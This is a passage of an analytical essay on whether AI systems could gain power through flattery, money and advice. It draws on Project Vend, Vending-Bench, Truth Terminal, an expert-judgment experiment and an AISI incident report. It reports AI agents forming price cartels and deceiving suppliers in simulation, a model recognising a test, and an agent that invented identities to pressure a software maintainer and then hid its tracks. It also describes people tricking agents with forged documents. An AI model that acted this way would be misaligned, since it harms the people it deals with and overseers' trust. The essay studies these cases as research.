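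OpenAI also reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by January 2026, but since August only paying customers had been able to choose it. If the company counted all users, and if one in twenty paid (another invented number), then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, which is still a small minority. That minority was enough to sway OpenAI when the company had just surprised its customers and was losing some of them, but not six months later.

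Developers can also train a model to discourage attachment. In a test on 507 difficult conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and the clinicians often disagreed about which answers were good. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* records that users had been calling GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". A developer that reduces unhealthy attachment may therefore lose some of the user approval it uses to train and sell its models.

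### Distrust and daily use

Sceptics might point out that most people say they don't trust AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

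This is unsurprising, since people asked about "AI" may think of deepfakes or lost jobs, even if they use it by asking a familiar chatbot to tidy up a letter. People also rely on things they doubt when checking would take longer than the task is worth. Someone who thinks chatbots make things up may still accept a chatbot's summary of a 40-page document to avoid reading it. Among employees who used AI at work, about two-thirds told the same researchers that they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

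Many people who say in surveys that they distrust AI therefore still trust it when they use it. Mercier's distinction between beliefs that guide behaviour and beliefs that people only profess applies here too, but this time it counts against the sceptics. General suspicion of AI offers little protection if it doesn't make people check the answers it gives them.

### Being liked, being relied on and directing people

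GPT-4o's users liked it, and some relied on it. Lai quotes one user who called the loss of the model a huge blow to their creative business and another who said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Some were willing to accept worse performance to keep it, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." This is stronger evidence of attachment than a high rating would be, because it involved giving something up.

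To direct people, a system would have to get them to do things that served its purposes and that they would not otherwise have done. The April update came closest, because it urged some users to act impulsively, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them did. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured a change in people's intentions towards someone they had quarrelled with. In both cases, the AI encouraged people to do what they were already inclined to do.

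Flattery is a limited route to power. A chatbot that is popular because it agrees with people would be giving up the behaviour that made them like it if it began asking them for money or telling them to defy their employers. Royal favourites had the same difficulty, and some managed it by asking for very little until a good opportunity came. No one knows how much a chatbot could ask for before its users became suspicious. Researchers could study this by having people receive the same mildly inconvenient advice from either a chatbot they had used for months or an unfamiliar one, and comparing how many in each group followed it.

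Reliance may be more useful than affection to a system with undesirable goals, since a doctor or an official may follow an AI's advice without feeling anything for the system. The people who grieved for GPT-4o noticed when OpenAI changed it, but someone who uses a model only to get through paperwork might not notice if its advice began to change.

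## AI systems that ran shops and raised money

The claim by Bengio and colleagues covers money that an AI system could earn, receive as a gift or steal. Since 2024, several systems have had the chance to make money from real people. They mostly earned very little, and in the best-known case the customers took advantage of the AI.

### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025 Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, to let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet where customers paid. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

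Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the model couldn't process the shop's whole history at once. It was less independent than this suggests, because its email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without making this clear to Claudius.

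Claudius missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

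Claudius's worst losses began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes that it then sold for less than it had paid.

Staff also talked Claudius into discounts, often just by asking. It handed out discount codes, let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount on an item that cost the shop $10 and was priced at $12 would turn a $2 profit into a $1 loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

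Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. A later Claude model beat professional canvassers at raising donations, but it was also trained to be helpful, so if Anthropic is right, it may still be easy to persuade. An AI that agrees too easily can be dangerous even if it seems less threatening than a scheming one, because anyone who can reach it, including a thief, can use it.

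At the end of March 2025 Claudius also became confused about what it was. It invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It said it had visited the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An agent this erratic could hardly carry out a long-term plan to gain power.

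### A manager, new tools and the same weakness

Anthropic then moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), says the changes largely eliminated weeks in which the shop lost money. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Anthropic thought these procedures were among the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London.

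The sums were still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, using six models between them. They had sold a little over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people, or about $2,000 per machine before costs.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Cash also wasn't good at arithmetic. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

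Bengio and colleagues worry about AI systems forming coalitions. The AI shopkeeper and its AI manager sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, so the manager was poorly placed to catch the shopkeeper's mistakes.

Staff continued to fool the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. During a vote on the manager's name, someone persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive.

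Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when Anthropic let them test the system in their newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The reporters also forged a document in which the company's board suspended the manager's powers. The manager accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

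### Are newer agents harder to fool?

An AI agent did better in a 2026 test. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. One editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and presented the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too.

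This is encouraging but limited evidence. Models are trained to refuse requests for illegal goods, so these refusals don't show that Vendo would also have refused a 25% discount to someone with a sob story. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person. That was sensible if the journalist had no authority to give the order, but it would be worrying if the agent's owner had given it. Vendo still made basic mistakes. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

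Andon Labs has also moved on to larger businesses. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a shop with a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The trade blog post *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* notes that at one early point the shop had taken in only $2,000.

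The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could run Anthropic's vending machine much better than the AI now does, but his company's own benchmark suggests they could.

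### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs had built a simulation called Vending-Bench before the office shop opened. In the original version from early 2025, agents started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. But results varied widely between runs, and some agents forgot orders or fell into long, confused exchanges that they never recovered from.

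The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates one year and scores an agent by its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The agent has to manage stock, prices and daily fees while some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year. The last column below compares each model's score with that figure.

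| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The first two scores are from early 2026. The others are from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both from late September. The best score nearly doubled in well under a year. The human figure is a calculation of what a good strategy would earn, so an ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less, as the volunteer did in the original version.

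Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that Fable 5.2 identified its situation as a test and even recalled reading the paper about it. Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

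In the simulation, the AI often did the cheating, a reversal of its role in the office shop. In a version where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

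The closest any of these systems came to theft was keeping goods it had not paid for. But the victims were simulated, and the agents had instructions to make as much money as they could. A model that suspects it is in a test may lie to suppliers it believes are fictional, even if it would not lie to real ones. It might also behave better than usual because it expects to be watched.

Real customers are harder for AI systems to win than simulated ones, who come to a vending machine already wanting a drink. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI systems come up with their own businesses and run them on the open internet. Eight of these businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. A new website has to find its customers, much as a campaign chatbot has to find voters who will reply.

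### Gifts to charity and to a chatbot

AI systems have also raised donations. In spring 2025 the non-profit Sage ran a public experiment called the AI Village. It gave four agents their own computers and a group chat, and asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. In about a month they raised roughly $2,000, most of it for Helen Keller International.

The agents did much of the work, including setting up a fundraising page and promoting it on social media. Sage set the goal and paid for the computers and models, and members of the public could watch and advise the agents. Some donors probably gave because they enjoyed the experiment. All of them could check that the charity was genuine, and they paid through a fundraising website that passed the money on to the charities. The agents never held the money, so donors didn't have to trust an AI with it.

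Truth Terminal came closer to raising money for itself. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, trained this chatbot partly on his own conversations with AI models. It posted on X, often about a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. In July 2024, after it had written about wanting money, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency inspired by the meme, called GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it. The coin's market value passed $1 billion the following month. People had also sent Truth Terminal's wallet coins that were soon worth over a million dollars on paper.

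The billion dollars was the coin's market value, not money the chatbot had. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so if there are a billion coins and someone pays $1 for one, the total is $1 billion even if buyers have spent only a few million. Traders held most of the coins, and anyone selling a large number at once would have driven the price down.

Ayrey had built the chatbot, screened its posts and controlled the wallet. Truth Terminal could not legally own the money, so it belonged to him or to whatever organisation he set up to hold it.

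Truth Terminal is better evidence for the claim than the charity fundraiser. The chatbot was not especially intelligent, yet it attracted a large gift for itself and then supporters who had a financial reason to spread its message. But the people who bought GOAT, a joke coin, were gambling on what other buyers would do, which did not require them to trust the chatbot. Many other chatbots and joke coins attracted nobody, so an AI system could not count on repeating Truth Terminal's success.

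### Who can own the money

Critics can point out that an AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't own property or sign a contract in its own name. Banks also have to verify their customers' identities, and a program has no identity documents. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market", but Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Claudius couldn't pay for stock by itself, because Anthropic made it ask a human before every purchase.

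These barriers matter because they leave a person in charge who can freeze an account or cancel an order. But a willing person can also supply everything the AI lacks, as Andon Labs openly did for Luna. American law allows software to make contracts on behalf of whoever uses it, even if no human has looked at the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings and closed sales without consulting the employees. The goods actually changed hands in one of the four parallel markets.

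Cryptocurrency removes some of the obstacles, since a wallet needs only a secret key and no proof of identity. Turning the coins into dollars usually requires an exchange that checks identities, though a human helper could also make that trade for the AI. The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested another route, in which a person sets up a company, writes rules that require it to follow an AI's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no human members. This route is doubtful, because many American states dissolve a company that stays without members for long.

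A helper who holds an account for an AI can keep the money, and the AI can't sue. The AI would have to keep the helper loyal through affection, payment or threats, or find one who didn't realise what the account was for. Criminals recruit such people to move stolen money, and banks look for accounts used this way. The legal barriers therefore make an AI system depend on gaining somebody's trust, though one person's trust may be enough.

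### How much money would matter?

The shops show that AI systems can earn a little money, and the AI Village and Truth Terminal show that people will give some. None of these cases involved an AI stealing from a real person.

Barnes's guess that a highly persuasive AI might take $100 million of extra effort to develop gives a sense of scale. GPT-6 Astra's profit in the simulation, after subtracting the initial $500, was about $15,000. To earn $100 million in a year at that rate, it would need

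100,000,000 / 15,000 ≈ 6,700 vending machines.

Unlike a human shopkeeper, an AI could run thousands of copies of itself. But each vending machine would need a site, stock and someone to fill it, and the best sites would soon run out. Andreessen gave $50,000, and it would take 2,000 gifts of that size to raise $100 million.

Influencing a single decision might cost far less. With $50,000 someone could commission a flattering report from a consultant or bribe a badly paid official, so a system with undesirable goals could have done some harm if it had controlled Truth Terminal's money.

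Luna received more than that before it had sold anything, because Andon Labs put $100,000 of its own money under the agent's management. A large company that let an AI system run its purchasing department would give it control of far more money, without the system having to earn it, ask for it or steal it.

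## Advice to professionals and officials

An AI system's influence is harder to trace when a professional takes its advice and then makes the decision than when a company knowingly puts it in charge of purchasing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on whether experts who take such advice still make the choices that matter.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

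In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend a paid advisory programme to all its members or end it. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to study whether one thing causes another. They worked with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code.

The analysts had to settle four questions of method before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each, either of which a competent analyst could defend. The last column, from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (2026), shows how often the analysts chose the option their agent favoured.

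| Question | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |

Levels adjustment compares farms inside and outside the programme after allowing for other differences between them, while difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups changed over time.

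Such choices can decide the outcome. Suppose that a cooperative has one large farm, which produces 800 tonnes and gains 1% from the programme, and two small ones, which produce 100 tonnes each and gain 7%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is

(1 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 5%.

If farms count by production, it is

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.2%.

The experiment's threshold for a worthwhile improvement was 3–4%, so one analyst would extend this invented programme and the other would end it, though neither would have made a mistake.

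For each analyst and each question, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent was not allowed to distort the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it. The researchers did not tell the analysts that the agent had a preference.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on average, whereas they would have done so about 50% of the time if it had no influence. If *m* is the share of choices that match the agent's preference, then the agent's favouring an option rather than its rival raises the chance that an analyst picks it by

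*m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1 = 0.72,

or 72 percentage points. This is what would happen if the agent settled 72% of the choices outright and the analysts ignored it on the rest, agreeing with it half the time by luck.

When an analyst had taken a side before the agent made its case, the analyst switched sides in 60% of cases if the agent favoured the other side and in 6% if it agreed.

These figures also suggest that the analysts often had no view to defend. The agent would have opposed an existing view about half the time, so analysts who always had one would have ended up with the agent's option in roughly (94% + 60%) / 2 = 77% of cases. To reach the overall figure of 86%, they must have had no view on at least about two-fifths of the questions, and more if they didn't always follow the agent on those. Mercier's open vigilance relies partly on people comparing a message with their existing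 beliefs, which doesn't help much when they have no opinion yet.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, takes this to mean that they unconsciously presented its analysis as their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with it. An analyst who has to explain why she counted every farm equally will naturally give a reason without saying where she first heard it.

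More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit. These analysts' sense of the agent's influence was unreliable, yet an essay in The Transmitter points out that people often rely on that feeling to judge whether AI is influencing their work.

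### How the agent affected the recommendation

A coin toss also decided whether the agent would favour extending the programme or ending it, but here the agent had less effect. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The researchers' main estimate of the difference was 17 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that a simpler analysis, which didn't adjust for participants' characteristics, gave a *p*-value of 0.037. Both tests were one-tailed, which means they looked for an effect in only one direction, and this makes it easier to reach the usual cut-off of 0.05.

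By this stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the threshold. An analyst who had calculated a gain of 6% had good reason to ignore an agent that wanted to end the programme. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly by shaping the evidence for it. A minister reading the report might well question the recommendation, but would be less likely to ask how the analyst had weighted the farms.

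The experiment used a single fictional task, and the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. The analysts had no farming experience, as Wright notes, and the cooperative's own board might have cared much more about whether small farms counted equally. Because both options were reasonable, following the agent was not an error. TecnoAndroid rightly points out that accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence.

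There was also no comparable group working without AI, because the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent were less experienced on average. Mediafax reports that six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and that their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. Experience may explain these differences, but the agent may also have improved the analysts' work while making it less independent, a trade-off an employer would probably accept.

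### Advisers with a harmful aim

The agent in the experiment above was honest about the data and had nothing to gain from the outcome. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that were trying to get people to make bad choices. The study randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

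Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options included a product that didn't exist and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated all four options before and after talking with the adviser for at least ten turns.

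| Adviser | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with listed techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The researchers also report effect sizes using Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

By convention, an *h* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The manipulative adviser's effect was 0.68 for both kinds of decision, and the effect of the version with the techniques was 0.64 for purchases and 0.67 for emotional problems. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the manipulative adviser and 35.8% with the neutral one. Those would make *h* about 0.54, while the figures in the table match the reported effect size.

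The list of techniques did not significantly change how often people switched to a harmful option, though it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, about 29% of those whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the simpler manipulative version and none for the neutral one. Most people still found the manipulative advisers helpful.

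Nobody in this study spent any money. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants couldn't look up reviews or ask a friend who owned one. Even with the neutral adviser, over a quarter of shopping decisions moved to a harmful option, which suggests that some of those options looked attractive anyway. The study shows that GPT-4o could manipulate people when its instructions rewarded this, not that it tended to do so. The participants also weren't professionals making decisions in their own field.

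Professionals don't always follow good advice either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. On average the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, partly because they often overrode the tool's confident predictions. Radiologists have years of training in examining scans themselves, whereas the analysts were choosing between methods that no check could show to be right or wrong.

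Other evidence suggests that people often fail to check advice even when there is a right answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and always had the option of saying they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, they chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

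### Ministers, civil servants and legislators

Some politicians openly consult chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, or whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman answered that Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

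Asking for opposing arguments is a sensible way to use a chatbot, and a prime minister also hears from colleagues, officials and the opposition. But outsiders can't tell which of Kristersson's decisions the chatbots changed, if any, and the experiment with analysts suggests that he might not know either.

Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant that helped people use government services online. The appointment was largely symbolic, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still held the legal authority. Rama later announced plans for AI assistants for the 83 members of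 parliament from his party. These might give AI more actual influence than Diella's title does if the members came to rely on them for what to say.

A less famous case in Brazil came closer to delegation. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. He had decided what the law was for, and his colleagues could have rejected it, but they didn't know that an AI had written what they were voting on.

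One way to distinguish advice from delegation is to ask what happens if the official does nothing. If Diella's choice of supplier took effect unless somebody objected, the government would have delegated the decision. If an official still had to choose and sign, Diella would be an adviser, whatever its title. Many cases fall between these two, with an official signing whatever the system has prepared.

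Much of the civil service's use of AI probably falls into this area, because it involves drafting and summarising. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A summary can influence a decision by leaving something out, even if it contains no recommendation. The survey of government employees that the AI Futures Project cites shows how common such tools have become, but not how closely people check their output.

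More recent figures on delegation come from outside government. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR analysed the conversations, which Anthropic dates to April and May 2026. The figure covers people who already use Claude, not workers in general. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted agents like the one in the analysts' experiment.

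### Influence without a struggle

The analysts' agent was a commercial product, and its honest arguments for one of two reasonable options were enough to settle most questions of method. The objection that Bengio and colleagues assume AI would have the necessary skill therefore fails where people freely give AI influence.

People may stop checking what AI systems do because checking takes too long. Inc. Russia describes an Anthropic study of its own staff, in which AI agents were working six hours for every human hour by August 2026. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. A professor at Drexel University adds that after a system has worked reliably for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result, although their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails.

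The analysts' working times show why competition might lead employers to drop these checks. Suppose an agent does cut a task from 90 minutes to 65, but an analyst needs ten minutes to think through the alternative to each of the four choices. The task then takes 105 minutes, longer than it would without AI. To save time, an employer would have to skip some of the checks, and a rival would have to do the same to match its prices.

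People may also fail to notice when an AI serves them poorly. In the project where Claude agents haggled over the belongings of 69 employees, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model in two of the four markets. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these markets and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. A government department that judged its AI adviser by staff satisfaction could easily miss a similar loss.

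### Do checks and competition solve the problem?

Critics can reply that an official rarely depends on a single adviser, but competing advisers help most if their errors differ. As an invented example, suppose that 100 agencies each estimate the effect of a similar programme, and that their advisers' leanings typically push each estimate up or down by σ = 2 percentage points. If the correlation between any two advisers' leanings is ρ, the typical error in the average of *n* estimates is

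σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With independent advisers, ρ is 0 and the typical error is 0.2 points. If many agencies use the same AI model and ρ is 0.5, the error is about 1.4 points, and hiring more advisers of the same kind will hardly reduce it. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that apparent agreement between experts might then reflect the model's assumptions instead of independent judgment.

Using AI systems from different developers might help. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two coding agents received a prompt that favoured conclusions supporting a hypothesis. They changed different parts of their analyses, and their changes across 193 decisions about method were essentially uncorrelated (−0.06). Comparing the analyses step by step could reveal this disagreement about method, but someone who read only the conclusions might take them for independent confirmation. For one agent,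 the prompt barely changed the distribution of the numerical estimates but made the written conclusions almost always favourable, so checking only the numbers would also have missed the problem.

Critics can also say that an AI's default preferences can sway advice without being part of a plan. The agent's preferences in the analysts' experiment came from coin tosses, so they served no goal, and across many analysts they would have pushed in both directions about equally. Ordinary models are not so evenly balanced. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that when agents were given data on medicine, elections and geopolitical forecasting, with no prescribed conclusion, their prior beliefs could bias the conclusions they reached. Such bias could distort policy in one direction for years without any system intending it, which would be a serious problem but a different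 one from an AI pursuing power.

The difference matters less for what an official should do, because an AI with undesirable goals could also favour whichever reasonable method suited those goals, and to an observer this would look like an ordinary opinion about statistics. Its influence would still be limited to options that people found reasonable. In the example of the three farms, it could move the estimate between 2.2% and 5%, but it could not get the cooperative to pay the programme's budget into the AI's account. To gain much more, it would have to make many small choices that all favoured its goals, or obtain a role in which nobody checked its choices.

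Officials can also influence the AI. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to try many analyses and report only the one that supports a preferred claim. A minister who wants to keep a programme could have an aide use agents to do this in an afternoon. The AI would then be adding to the power the minister already had.

The same speed could make hidden choices visible. Turner recommends standing instructions that make an agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusions. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, and an agent could run them all. If 15 supported extending the programme, the agent's preferences would hardly matter, but if only eight did, the minister would know that she could not decide from the figures alone.

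## Agents that pressed people without being asked

In nearly all the cases so far, somebody had told the AI system to persuade, sell or advise. Such cases show capability but give little evidence of propensity, or what a system tends to do unprompted. In 2026 two AI agents pressured real people although, as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked them to. Both were trying to get code into open-source software, which anyone may copy and suggest changes to. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept, and in both cases the maintainer rejected the agent's code.

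### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks, where the agents had to find a target such as a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour.

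AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Since 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, about one in five Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

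That agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used these identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

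Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the instructions didn't forbid it because AISI hadn't thought that necessary. AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to complete a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

This is roughly what the instrumental convergence argument predicts, since the maintainer's approval would have helped the agent find the piece of data it was looking for. There is no sign that the agent sought power over the maintainer for any other purpose.

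### Did the agent treat the maintainer as a real person?

An agent in a cyber exercise might mistakenly assume that everyone it meets is part of the exercise, and Mythos 5 did refer to the people it targeted as "personas". If it had good reason to assume this, the incident would be much weaker evidence that it tends to deceive people.

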